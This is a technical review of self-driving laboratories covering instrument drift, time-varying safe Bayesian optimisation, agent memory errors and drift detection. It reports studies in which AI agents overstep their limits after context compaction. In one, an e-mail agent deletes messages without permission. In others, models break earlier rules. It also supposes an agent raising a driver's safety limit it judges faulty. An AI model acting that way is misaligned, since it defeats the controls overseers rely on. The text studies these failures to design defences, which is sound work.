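For example, a laboratory might measure one recipe nine times in the first week and get 70 per cent each time. By week ten its heater has weakened, and the same recipe gives 60 per cent. If the model assumes measurement noise of 1 point, it now predicts 69 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The true value is now 60, but the tenth result has made the model slightly more certain, even though it contradicts the first nine. Many programs re-estimate the noise as data come in, which would widen the uncertainty here, but they would still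 give all ten results equal weight.

### Drift that looks like an effect of the recipe

A drifting instrument can also make a useless change of recipe look like an improvement. Suppose that each reading is

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *dt* + noise,

where *x* is the reaction temperature, *b* is its real effect on the yield, *t* is the number of the experiment and *d* is the drift per experiment. If the software raises the temperature by *c* degrees each time, *x* and *t* rise together, and the data show an apparent temperature effect of *b* + *d*/*c*. Statisticians call this confounding, and no analysis of those readings alone can separate *b* from *d*.

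If the software raises the temperature from 80 to 120 °C in steps of 1 °C while the detector's reading drifts up by 0.1 points per experiment, the last reading will be 4 points higher than the first even if temperature has no effect. The software's model would then predict better results at higher temperatures, and the software would continue towards the temperature limit. A downward drift would hide a real gain from heating.

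Real optimisers jump around more than this, especially early, but they tend to stay near the best recipe found so far later in a campaign, so recipe and time still become correlated. If the correlation between temperature and time is 0.95, their effects can still be separated, but the standard error of each estimate is 3.2 times what it would be if the temperatures had been tested in random order.

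The remedy is to repeat old recipes at random times. If the laboratory runs the 80 °C recipe again at the end and gets a reading 4 points higher, temperature can't be the reason. With noise of 1 point per measurement, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a single repeat is fairly convincing and a few would be conclusive. The timing should be random because repeats run every Monday morning would always follow an idle weekend or a recent reagent refill, which could affect the readings. Repeating several different recipes also helps, since a gain error distorts high readings more than low ones.

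Optimisers don't reliably repeat earlier experiments on their own. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that Bayesian optimisation sometimes proposes a condition it has already tested, which helps check reproducibility, but that users can exclude tested conditions to explore only new recipes. A laboratory that excludes them loses its most direct evidence of drift. Letting the software decide what to repeat isn't enough either, because it will mostly choose recipes that currently look good.

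Repeating an experiment can show that something changed between two dates, but a higher reading could come from a drifted detector or from a real change in the reaction. To tell these apart, the laboratory needs a control sample with a known result.

### Letting old results lose weight

Bogunovic and colleagues put the passage of time into the model itself. They assume that the true relation between recipe and outcome changes a little after every experiment:

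*f*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = √(1 − *ε*) *f*ₜ(*x*) + √*ε* *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*).

Here *f*ₜ is the true response at experiment *t*, *g*ₜ₊₁ is a new random function with the same typical spread and smoothness, and *ε* is the rate of change. The response stays the same if *ε* = 0 and is unrelated to the previous one if *ε* = 1. The square roots make the squared weights add up to 1, which keeps the overall spread constant.

Every step multiplies the correlation with the past by √(1 − *ε*), so after Δ*t* experiments the correlation is (1 − *ε*)^(Δ*t*/2). The software multiplies the ordinary kernel by this factor and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged. With *ε* = 0.01, an exact result from 100 experiments ago has a correlation of 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605 with the present response to the same recipe. It therefore reduces the standard deviation only to √(1 − 0.605²) ≈ 0.80 of its original value, or by about a fifth.

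| Age of an exact result, in experiments | Correlation with the present | Share of the original standard deviation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.78 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 80% |
| 300 | 0.22 | 98% |

A result from 100 experiments ago therefore affects a prediction about as much as a new result one length scale away, such as the 100 °C measurement when the model predicts the result at 110 °C.

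How long that takes depends on the laboratory. The dye-mixing robot runs 100 experiments in about eight hours, but the antibody culture, with one decision a day, would need more than three months. *Time-varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Non-constant Evaluation Time* (2020) extends the approach to experiments of unequal length. This matters when a campaign mixes ten-minute tests with overnight syntheses, because reagents age with time, whether or not experiments are running, while pump seals wear with use.

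Bogunovic and colleagues compared this gradual forgetting with a simpler method that discards all data at regular intervals. Both methods chose the recipe with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the predicted outcome plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They measured regret, the gap between the best outcome available at that moment and the outcome obtained. In simulations, gradual forgetting had lower regret at every rate of change they tried. The resetting method did worst just after each reset, when it had to learn everything again.

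They also used real readings from 46 temperature sensors in a building. Every ten minutes the software could switch on one sensor, and its task was to pick the hottest. They used three days of readings as training data, then ran each method on the next two days. The ordinary Gaussian process did well for a short time, but old readings gradually misled it until it was barely better than picking sensors at random. The method that gradually forgot old readings did best. However, the hottest spot in a building can move within hours, so an ordinary model would probably take much longer to fail in a laboratory whose equipment drifts over weeks.

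The rate *ε* is usually unknown. In simulations where the true value was 0.01, overestimating it raised the regret slowly. Underestimating it slightly did little harm, but beyond a certain point the regret rose fast, and the ordinary model with *ε* = 0 did worst of the settings shown. These results favour choosing a value on the high side, at least when the only downside is a lower yield.

The software can also estimate *ε* from past data by finding the value that makes those data most probable. If the recipes changed steadily over the campaign, this estimate can also be confounded, because a slow drift and a real effect of the recipe can fit the data equally well. Randomised repeats therefore help here too.

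Some loss is unavoidable when the response keeps changing. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently smooth responses, the expected total regret of any method grows at least in proportion to *ε* times the number of experiments. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) shows that a constant amount of exploration is enough to keep the average regret bounded, because discounting old data prevents the model from becoming permanently overconfident about any one recipe. Earlier analyses required the software to explore more and more as a campaign went on, and their upper limit on the average regret grew with the campaign's length.

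The model doesn't account for the direction of change, so it fits some equipment poorly. If a heater weakens steadily, the model's uncertainty about old results grows, but it doesn't predict that the heater will weaken further. It is also slow to respond to sudden changes, such as a shift in temperature readings after a thermocouple is knocked. Bogunovic and colleagues suggest combining it with methods that detect abrupt changes.

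### How SafeOpt certifies a setting

Old data are more dangerous when the software uses them to decide what is safe. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is one of the first Bayesian optimisation methods with safety limits. It learns which settings are safe as it runs, so it can be useful where nobody knows the exact limits in advance. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

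1. People supply a starting set of one or more settings that they know to be safe.
2. The software fits one Gaussian process to the outcome it wants to improve and another to each safety margin *c*(*x*), which must not fall below zero.
3. For every setting it calculates a confidence interval, *μ*(*x*) ± √*β* *s*(*x*), where *β* controls how cautious it is. The lower end, *l*(*x*), is a pessimistic estimate of the safety margin.
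4. It certifies a new setting *x*′ if some certified setting *x* satisfies *l*(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ 0. The constant *L* is the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.
5. Among the certified settings, it identifies those that might give the best outcome and those whose measurement might allow it to certify more settings. It runs the most uncertain of these, adds the result to its data and returns to step 3.

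For the vessel that must stay below 150 °C, the safety margin is 150 minus the peak temperature during a run. Suppose the starting setpoint is 130 °C and, after a few runs, the lower bound on the margin is 15 °C. If the peak rises by at most 1.5 °C for each degree added to the setpoint, the software can certify setpoints up to 130 + 15/1.5 = 140 °C. It then runs the vessel at 140 °C and finds a lower bound of 6 °C, which extends the certified range to 144 °C. The steps get smaller as the peak temperature nears the limit.

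This procedure is careful as long as the equipment stays the same. But SafeOpt adds settings to its certified set and never removes them. If the cooling coil fouls and peak temperatures rise by half a degree a week, a setpoint of 144 °C that had 2 °C to spare becomes unsafe after four weeks. It stays in the certified set, and the software may return to it months later because the yield there now looks promising. Settings at the edge of the certified range have the smallest safety margins, and SafeOpt deliberately explores near that edge.

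New measurements don't fully solve the problem, because the ordinary Gaussian process averages them with the old ones. After nine runs with a peak of 143 °C, a tenth with a peak of 149 °C would move the prediction by less than a degree.

### Certificates that expire

Li and colleagues modified SafeOpt so that certificates can lapse. Their version, TVSafeOpt, uses a kernel that reduces the weight of old results, much like the one above. It also needs a number *v*, the most that any safety margin can change between one experiment and the next. After each experiment the software widens the old confidence intervals by *v* in both directions before combining them with the new data. It then certifies *x*′ only if

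*l*(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) − *v* ≥ 0,

which reserves enough margin for one more step of change. If *v* is 0.1 °C per experiment, a setpoint with a lower bound of 6 °C can rely on its old interval for about 60 experiments. After that it needs recent data, from the same setpoint or one near it, to stay certified. If no settings remain, the software stops.

Given these rules, Li and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, where the user chooses *δ*, every certified setting is safe throughout the campaign. The proof depends on several assumptions:

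- The starting settings really are safe, with some margin, at the beginning.
- The safety margins vary smoothly, and *L* and *v* are correct.
- Measurement errors are independent and average zero.

The third assumption fails when the sensor that measures the safety margin drifts. The vessel can then exceed its true limit by as much as the sensor's error, as with the corrected commands in *Safe-SDL*. TVSafeOpt can track a vessel that is getting hotter only while the thermometer is accurate.

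Constants such as *v* are also hard to estimate, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their practical version omits these constants and certifies every setting whose lower bound is at least zero. It is easier to use, but the published proof relies on the constants. A laboratory could derive *v* from its maintenance records, but a value based on ordinary wear would not cover a blocked cooling line.

Experimenters can be similarly tempted to narrow the confidence intervals by lowering *β*. Bogunovic and colleagues found the theoretical value too conservative and used a smaller one in their tests. That does no harm in a search for the hottest sensor, but in SafeOpt it weakens the safety guarantee.

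### Tests of the time-varying method

Li and colleagues first tested SafeOpt and TVSafeOpt on an artificial problem with two settings, in which the safe region moved back and forth. The two methods started from the same safe point. That point was unsafe at steps 30 and 170. SafeOpt still counted it as safe both times, while TVSafeOpt dropped it. At all three moments shown, every point that TVSafeOpt certified as safe was in fact safe. TVSafeOpt's total regret was 77 per cent lower than SafeOpt's.

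The second test simulated a gas-pumping station with three compressors, using data on demand, operating conditions and wear. With its expiring certificates, TVSafeOpt still certified some unsafe settings, but 74 per cent fewer than SafeOpt did. It also certified 40 per cent less of the region that really was safe, and its performance was worse, with total regret 75 per cent higher.

This simulation is closer to a laboratory than the moving region is, but wear affected only the compressors' power consumption. The safety limits moved because operating conditions changed, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method works when a worn part moves the limit, as a fouled cooling coil would.

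Li and colleagues also discuss an alternative that resumes exploration from a backup policy when it detects a change, so a stable laboratory would not keep giving up safe settings. They object that the detector may not respond reliably while the change is happening, which is when it is most needed.

### When forgetting brings back a hazard

Discarding old data also discards evidence of danger. Suppose a recipe boils over and yields only 30 per cent in a laboratory where yields average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points. The software avoids the recipe at first. But with *ε* = 0.01, the predicted yield rises to 38 per cent after 100 experiments and to 46 per cent after 300, although nobody has tried the recipe again. Over those 300 experiments, the prediction's standard deviation grows from zero to almost 10 points.

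An optimiser that scores recipes by the prediction plus two standard deviations would now rate this one highly. If the best current recipe scores 64, the dangerous recipe overtakes it after about 265 experiments. Periodic resets are worse, because they erase the record of the boil-over at once and the software immediately starts exploring again.

In TVSafeOpt, growing uncertainty has the opposite effect. It lowers the pessimistic estimate of a setting's safety margin, so the software stops certifying the setting as safe when the margin becomes too uncertain. This protects only against hazards that the laboratory has defined as safety margins and can measure. If nobody thought to define a margin for foaming, the software will record the boil-over only as a poor yield, and that record will lose influence as it ages, like any other.

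A high value of *ε* is therefore more harmful than the regret figures suggest. One solution is to let the software's yield predictions fade but keep a separate list of conditions that caused a dangerous event. The software excludes those conditions until somebody has a reason to remove them from the list. Old evidence that a setting is safe should still expire, because the equipment may have deteriorated since.

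This will sometimes exclude a good recipe. If the boil-over came from a faulty stirrer that has since been replaced, the entry is out of date, and over a long campaign such entries could rule out much of the search space. But a person can review an exclusion and lift it, whereas if the optimiser no longer uses the event, its output won't show that there was anything to review.

### A replay of microfluidics experiments

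*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence on how a fixed model copes with a faulty instrument. Zhang, an independent researcher, ran no wet experiments and instead used six public tables of experiments that made droplets, liposomes and similar particles in narrow channels or by related methods. The study treated each of 107 groups of results, such as those from one device or one chemical, as a new laboratory. For each group, the software learned from the other results in the same table, then searched the group for a recorded condition whose result was within 10 per cent of a target. It could make at most 20 "measurements", each of which was a lookup of a recorded result.

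Zhang multiplied every result in the group by 0.8 or 1.2 to imitate a faulty instrument. The table gives the average number of measurements needed.

| Strategy | No error | Readings 20% low | Readings 20% high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the model from the first measurement | 2.80 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| Take two random measurements, then search and update | 3.31 | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Never update an ordinary model | 3.79 | 5.16 | 4.50 |
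| Never update a perfect prior | 1.23 | 7.28 | 5.81 |

The "perfect prior" was a model fitted to all the correct results in the group, so it in effect already contained the answers. It was by far the fastest with an accurate instrument and the slowest with a faulty one. Suppose the target reading is 120 micrometres and the instrument reads 20 per cent high. This fixed model picks a condition that really produces 120-micrometre droplets, gets a reading of 144, and then tries another condition with nearly the same prediction. A model that updates can learn from the first miss that its predictions are too low for this instrument.

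The definition of success in this test matters for safety because updating makes a model agree with its instrument, whether or not the instrument is accurate. Zhang set the target on the faulty instrument's scale, so the updating software succeeded when the reading was 120 micrometres, although the droplets were really 100 micrometres wide. Matching the reading to the target is right if the process has changed and the readings are accurate. But if the instrument is wrong, the software has quickly found the wrong droplets, just as a heater controller with a drifting sensor holds the wrong temperature.

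The error was also constant throughout, so all the new data were consistent with one another. In a real campaign with growing drift, the early measurements would gradually become misleading too. Most searches ended after a few measurements, so we can learn little from the figures about a model that has been updating for months. Zhang's main model was a set of decision trees, not a Gaussian process.

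Zhang tested Gaussian processes separately, and the results matter for SafeOpt, whose certificates depend on accurate confidence intervals. Intervals meant to contain 90 per cent of results contained 86 and 88 per cent when the test data were a random sample from the same tables as the training data, but only 71 per cent for channel shapes missing from the training data and 70 per cent for missing chemicals. These were different devices and substances, so coverage may fall less for one device that ages slowly. A laboratory can measure the drop by counting how often new results fall outside the predicted intervals, and should stop relying on old certificates if that share starts to rise.

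## How an agent's memory carries errors forward

A programmer can make an optimiser give old results less weight, but an agent also stores written notes, such as "this batch of starting material needs extra catalyst". These notes usually have no error bar and often no date, so the agent may trust them as much in the tenth week as on the day it wrote them.

### What an agent keeps

Before each step, an agent's language model reads its context, a text that includes the goal, the instructions, earlier commands and the instruments' output. The context window is the most text the model can read at once, which for some current models is about a million tokens (words or parts of words). Qin and colleagues kept each of their agent's dye campaigns in one conversation, but a campaign lasting weeks wouldn't fit in the window. If each experiment added 3,000 tokens, a million-token window would fill after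 about 330 experiments, which the dye robot could finish in 28 hours.

When the context gets too long, the software around the agent usually asks the model to summarise its work, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents often compact well before the context window is full, because models become less accurate as the context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information.

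Agents can also store information outside the context. Many save a record of each task and its result, and look up the most similar records when a new task arrives. Some save step-by-step procedures, programs they have written, or rules they have inferred from several records. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses "misevolution" for cases in which an agent that changes through its own experience develops harmful behaviour. It points out that this can happen without an outside attacker, through the agent's model, memory, tools or workflow.

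### A pump fault that becomes a chemical rule

An agent can record a mechanical fault in its memory as a fact about chemistry, as in this invented example. A pump should add 1 millilitre of catalyst solution to each reaction, but its seal has worn and it delivers only 0.8. The yield falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The laboratory opened a new batch of starting material on the same day, so the agent writes a note: "New batch is less reactive. Use 25 per cent more catalyst."

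For the next experiment, the agent finds this note and requests 1.25 millilitres. The worn pump delivers 80 per cent of that, or 1 millilitre, and the yield returns to 70 per cent. The agent adds "confirmed" to its note, but extra catalyst would have raised the yield whether the batch or the pump was at fault. Weighing the dispensed liquid would have shown which it was.

A month later, a technician replaces the pump's seal. The agent still requests 1.25 millilitres of catalyst, and the pump now delivers all of it. The repair has made the laboratory more dangerous, even though it was done correctly and nobody changed the recipe. If the reaction releases heat in proportion to the catalyst, the vessel in the earlier cooling example now gives off 250 watts instead of 200 and settles at 70 °C instead of 60.

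Deleting the note might not solve the problem. The laboratory's records now contain a month of successful experiments at 1.25 millilitres, and an agent that searches them for a good procedure could easily infer the same rule again.

### Agents repeat the answers they retrieve

The best evidence that agents copy old mistakes comes from software tasks. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network from its traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini. Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples and, before each new task, retrieved one to four that resembled it.

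The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's answer resembled the old answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps when the old answer was right, but when the old answer was wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the agent then saves its new answer, it has two wrong examples to retrieve in later tasks.

The team compared four policies for saving completed tasks. The table gives the share of tasks that each agent got right.

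| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a comparison with the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing for two of the agents and made almost no difference for the third. To check whether stored errors were responsible, the team reran the driving task with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's old answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the gap between the original and corrected runs widened over time for the agent that saved everything and for the one that relied on a language model's approval. In another test, the team put errors into the driving agent's initial examples, and its success rate dropped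 rapidly within 500 tasks.

The most successful policy was meant to represent review by a careful human, but the team simulated the reviewer by looking up the right answer. A research laboratory can't do that, because nobody knows the right answer yet. In the pump example, a reviewer who saw the yield return to 70 per cent would probably have approved the note.

### Rules that come back after deletion

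*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) examines how a deleted rule can return, a process the paper calls error reproduction. A stored rule influences the agent's actions, those actions enter its records, and the agent later infers the same rule from them.

Their alternative keeps the records but not the rules. For each new task, the agent either reads similar records directly or uses them to write temporary guidance, which it discards afterwards. They tested this design on text simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments, using three models that anyone can download. After ten rounds of practice, the agents that wrote temporary guidance succeeded in 59.9 per cent of new tasks on average. Agents that reused raw records reached 53.5 per cent, and those that stored rules reached 49.0 per cent. Agents that stored both reached 49.3 per cent,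 so adding rules to the records lowered the average.

A more direct test changed only whether the agent kept its guidance. With Llama-4-Scout, keeping it cut success on household tasks from 54.7 to 26.7 per cent. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, which was much better at these tasks, success fell only from 96.0 to 92.7 per cent. Stored guidance may therefore do less harm to more capable agents, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

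The evidence that errors lead to new errors is weaker. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found links between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation, but they identified faulty rules by their association with failure, which doesn't prove that the rules caused the failures. They acknowledge that their design still lets errors return through the records. It would delete the note about extra catalyst but keep the records of the month of experiments at 1.25 millilitres.

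### A safety condition that disappears from a summary

Memory can also fail by losing something true. In another invented example, a technician notices on Wednesday that the stirrer in reactor 2 sometimes slips. She types an instruction telling the agent to add reagent no faster than 1 millilitre a minute until she has fixed the stirrer. The agent obeys for two days. On Friday night the conversation reaches its limit, and the agent writes a summary that includes the best yield, the next settings to try and the remaining stock of reagents, but omits the technician's instruction.

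On Saturday the optimiser proposes 4 millilitres a minute, within the pump's normal range, and the agent runs the experiment. The stirrer slips, and when it catches again, the reagent that has built up reacts all at once. The technician's warning was correct and the agent had followed it, but by Saturday the warning was no longer available to the model.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of failure with an e-mail agent in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked it to suggest messages to delete but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted e-mails without permission in 30 of the sessions. The summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those 30. In a wider set of tests, summaries and other ways of shortening a conversation kept only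 17 per cent of such instructions on average.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, on requests that conflicted with a rule given earlier in the session. No model broke the rule while the full conversation was available. After the conversation had been summarised once, the models broke it in 30 per cent of runs. In a check on five of the models, they broke the rule in 38 per cent of cases when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it.

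Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general norms, such as not destroying a live database. Models learn the general norms in training, so they have a reason to follow them even without the rule. The instruction about reactor 2 is an extreme case of a local rule. Even after forgetting its instructions, a model might refuse to mix two notoriously dangerous chemicals, but it won't have learned in training that this particular stirrer slips.

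Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In Chen's tests, the violation rate rose to 78 per cent after four rounds, and an agent running for a month might go through dozens. However, these summaries were deliberately short, and violations fell from 28 per cent with 15-word summaries to 7 per cent with 300-word ones. The model that wrote the summary also mattered more than the model that acted on it, so a laboratory could reduce the risk by testing several models as summarisers.

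Stronger models in realistic software also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave long programming and research tasks to models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. One set of tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

More frequent compaction hardly changed the task scores of the two models with million-token windows. The agents could recover facts about the work by rereading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also found that, in sessions with real users, summaries were about six times as likely to drop instructions about how to work or what to avoid as descriptions of what to build. A laboratory that judged its agent by its yields would therefore see no sign that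 a safety condition had been lost.

### What laboratory agents have shown

There is much less evidence on memory from laboratories. AutoLabs, an agent system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns a chemist's request into instructions for a laboratory robot. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that its developers tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times. Some versions could retrieve earlier procedures that people had validated. Retrieval improved the results of almost every experiment in one configuration, but made results worse in another.

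The retrieved text sometimes contained irrelevant details or instructions that conflicted with the task. The agent therefore has to check both that a stored procedure worked before and that it fits the new experiment. Xiong and colleagues found a similar problem in their software agents. Some stored tasks looked like the new one but were consistently poor guides to it, and deleting them improved performance.

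AutoLabs also lost track of its original instructions as conversations grew longer, so its developers divided the work among five specialised agents, each starting with its own short set of instructions. This agrees with a finding by Wang, Zhang and colleagues that, on one set of conversations, summaries of 10,000 tokens of text kept about 90 per cent of the instructions, and a smaller share as the text got longer. However, agents can leave something out each time they hand over work.

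The dye-mixing agent is a more encouraging example. In two of its three campaigns, it checked for measurement drift on its own initiative, and in one of these it also gave recent results more weight. An ordinary Gaussian process does neither. The agent had repeated nearly identical mixtures in search of a lucky reading, and these repeats were also good data for a drift check. Qin and colleagues don't say what the checks found.

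Neither system had to judge a note from an earlier campaign. AutoLabs had no persistent memory, though its developers planned to add it. Qin and colleagues blocked their agent's access to previous campaigns to keep the comparison with Bayesian optimisation fair. We can't tell from either system how an agent would treat a two-month-old note about a pump that somebody has since replaced.

### How far the software results apply to laboratories

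The basic mechanisms should carry over to laboratories, because laboratory agents use the same kinds of language model and the same summarising software. A summary can drop a sentence about a stirrer as easily as one about an inbox. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the model, the length of the summary and the task, and because several of the experiments were designed to make failures visible.

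Laboratory results are harder to check than most software tasks, which a program can immediately mark right or wrong, because they come from instruments that may be faulty. The equipment also changes. When a pump seal wears or somebody replaces it, the right dose setting changes, even for a recipe that the agent has already run a hundred times. Xiong and colleagues tested their agents on a changing workload by giving them one type of task after another, and performance generally stayed close to that of an agent whose workload didn't change. But in their test, the correct answers to the old tasks stayed correct.

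Laboratories also have protections that the software tests lacked. No safeguard blocked the e-mail agent's delete command, but if a laboratory agent forgets a vessel's temperature limit and exceeds it, an interlock should still trip. Interlocks protect only against the hazards they were designed for, and none enforced the technician's temporary instruction.

The oldest finding, that agents imitate the records they retrieve, came mainly from a small, outdated model, though Xiong and colleagues saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The newer work on stored rules suggests that memory still misleads some 2026 models. The evidence that summaries lose instructions is stronger, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both showed the problem. None of the memory studies tested Claude Opus 5, which ran the dye campaigns, so that model may lose fewer rules than these figures suggest.

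### Keeping the useful notes

Erasing an agent's memory after every campaign would be the simplest protection, but it would also erase what the agent had learned about the equipment. If an agent has recorded that a pump draws in air after standing idle for a weekend, it can flush the line on Monday instead of spoiling the first experiment again. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, even flawed memory was usually better than none. Agents with no memory of earlier tasks succeeded in about 41 per cent of new ones on average, compared with 49 per cent for agents that stored rules and more for those that kept records.

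Checking each note before saving it preserves more of this benefit, but the check has to be accurate. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When the software compared results with the correct answers, deletion raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent. When a language model judged the results instead, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, probably because the model misjudged useful records and deleted them.

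In a laboratory, a reliable check often requires another experiment. Before saving the note about the new batch, the agent could weigh a dose from the pump and repeat the reaction with the old batch. These checks take robot time and material, so they make most sense for notes that would change a dose, a temperature or a safety limit. A person's review takes less equipment time but can miss errors. R&D World reports that an expert engineer working with AutoLabs overlooked missing stirring commands and a delay that disabled a timed experiment.

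A note should also include its source and date. "New batch is less reactive" is much more useful if the note also lists the experiments behind it, the pump and balance used, the date of the last calibration and the explanations the agent hasn't ruled out. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that could supply much of this information. PUDA sits between an agent and the instruments. It records every command with its time, machine and run number, together with the device's response, and links them to the resulting data.

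With such records, a technician who finds a worn seal could look up every experiment that used the pump since its last good check. The laboratory could then mark those experiments as doubtful, along with any notes based on them. Marking them would also make a deleted rule less likely to return, if the agent ignores marked records when it infers new rules. The log wouldn't reveal the fault itself, because it would show only the requested dose.

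Giving notes an expiry date is also easy, but the catalyst note became dangerous on the day of the repair, which nobody could have predicted when setting the date. It would be better to suspend every note that depends on a part when somebody replaces that part. This works only if the system has recorded the source of each note, because the catalyst note mentions the starting material and not the pump. A routine repair could, however, suspend dozens of sound notes, and the laboratory would have to retest the ones it still needs. Warnings should stay in force until a person reviews them, as with the optimiser's list of dangerous conditions.

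### Rules and drivers that the agent cannot change

Safety rules shouldn't depend on what the agent chooses to remember. Chen tested a solution called pinning, in which the software stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every summary. Violations fell from 30 per cent to zero. The pinned rule used only about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99 per cent of the permitted actions in a separate test. Putting the rule in the system message, the fixed instructions that many agent programs preserve through compaction, worked equally well.

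Pinning requires a person or program to recognise that a sentence is a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a program that picks out such instructions and keeps them apart from the summary, and it retained over 90 per cent of them. It could still miss the instruction about reactor 2. A pinned rule also stays until somebody removes it, so the laboratory might keep adding reagent slowly for weeks after the technician has repaired the stirrer, which is safe but wastes time.

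An agent can break a rule even when it can read it. In a second set of 100 sessions in the e-mail experiment, the user repeated the instruction after compaction, and the agent still deleted messages without permission in 13 of them. Chen's pinned rules worked better, but a limit that protects people should be built into the equipment or its control software so that it doesn't depend on the agent's compliance.

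PUDA puts part of this protection in the drivers, the programs that translate a command such as "dispense 1 millilitre" into signals for a particular machine. Engineers write and review the drivers. An agent can choose a command and fill in the values, but it can't rewrite the driver during an experiment. Before a command reaches the machine, PUDA checks that the command exists, has all the necessary inputs and uses values within the allowed range.

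If the technician had lowered the pump's maximum rate to 1 millilitre a minute in the driver, the agent could have forgotten her message without consequences. The same kind of limit wouldn't have stopped the extra catalyst, because 1.25 millilitres is an ordinary dose. Ren and colleagues say that PUDA doesn't calibrate instruments or guarantee that every command is safe, and they report no measurements of how many dangerous commands it blocks. Fixed drivers also have a drawback, because an agent that finds a fault in one at night has to stop or work around it until an engineer can review a correction.

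Other researchers give agents more freedom. In Zhu, Lu and colleagues' *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware–Software Harness* (2026), agents revise the device software between tests. The system displayed colours in augmented-reality glasses and measured them with a spectrometer, but its original software had no command for holding a chosen colour during a measurement. A revised version added one and passed 12 live tests. In one demonstration, the system then used spectrometer feedback to reduce the difference between the displayed and target colours from 19.8 to 1.2 on a standard scale.

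Each revision comes with the reason for it, a fingerprint that identifies the exact version of the software, and checks against known references. These precautions are sensible, and the worst likely result of a bad revision was a wrong colour. In a chemical reactor, a bad revision could do more harm. If an agent was convinced that a new batch needed more catalyst and the driver rejected the larger dose, the agent might decide the driver was faulty and raise the limit. PUDA would also let an agent draft that change between experiments, but an engineer would have to review it before the pump could use it.

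## Detecting drift and faults while experiments continue

The log can look normal while a thermometer drifts or a pump wears out. To find such a fault during a campaign, a laboratory needs either a measurement with a known correct result or a second, independent source of information.

### Control samples

A control sample is a sample with a known result, measured repeatedly to check the equipment. It tests only the steps it goes through. A sealed vial of stable dye tests only the optical plate reader, while a known recipe prepared from scratch also tests the pumps, reagents, heater and stirrer. It is worth running both, because if only the fresh preparation starts to give a different result, the fault is somewhere before the plate reader.

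Control samples can also age. A laboratory can guard against this by filling many vials from one batch and leaving most sealed. When a control reading shifts, the robot measures an unopened vial. If that reading is correct, the old sample has changed and the instrument is probably fine.

When a control fails, every result since the last control that passed is in doubt, so the interval between controls should depend on how much work the laboratory is willing to repeat. With one control every six hours, the dye-mixing robot would spend little more than 1 per cent of its time on controls, and a failure would cast doubt on about 72 mixtures.

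The optimiser should not decide when to run controls, because a rule such as expected improvement gives almost no value to a control sample with a known, ordinary result. An agent might run controls, but it could also skip them or lose the instruction when it summarises its conversation. It is safer to have a separate program insert a control at a random moment in each six-hour period, and to prevent both the optimiser and the agent from cancelling it.

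### Three control charts

Control readings vary even when nothing is wrong, so the laboratory needs a rule for deciding when a change is real. Let *μ* be the average control reading when the equipment works properly and *σ* the standard deviation. The simplest rule is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading *x* falls outside

*μ* ± 3*σ*.

A control chart that flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm about once in 370 samples, if the readings are independent and follow a normal distribution. The chart is good at detecting large errors, but it doesn't take earlier readings into account, so a long run of slightly high values doesn't trigger it.

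A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up small deviations. It first converts each reading to standard deviations, *y*ₙ = (*x*ₙ − *μ*)/*σ*, and then keeps two running sums:

*C*⁺ₙ = max(0, *C*⁺ₙ₋₁ + *y*ₙ − *k*)

*C*⁻ₙ = max(0, *C*⁻ₙ₋₁ − *y*ₙ − *k*)

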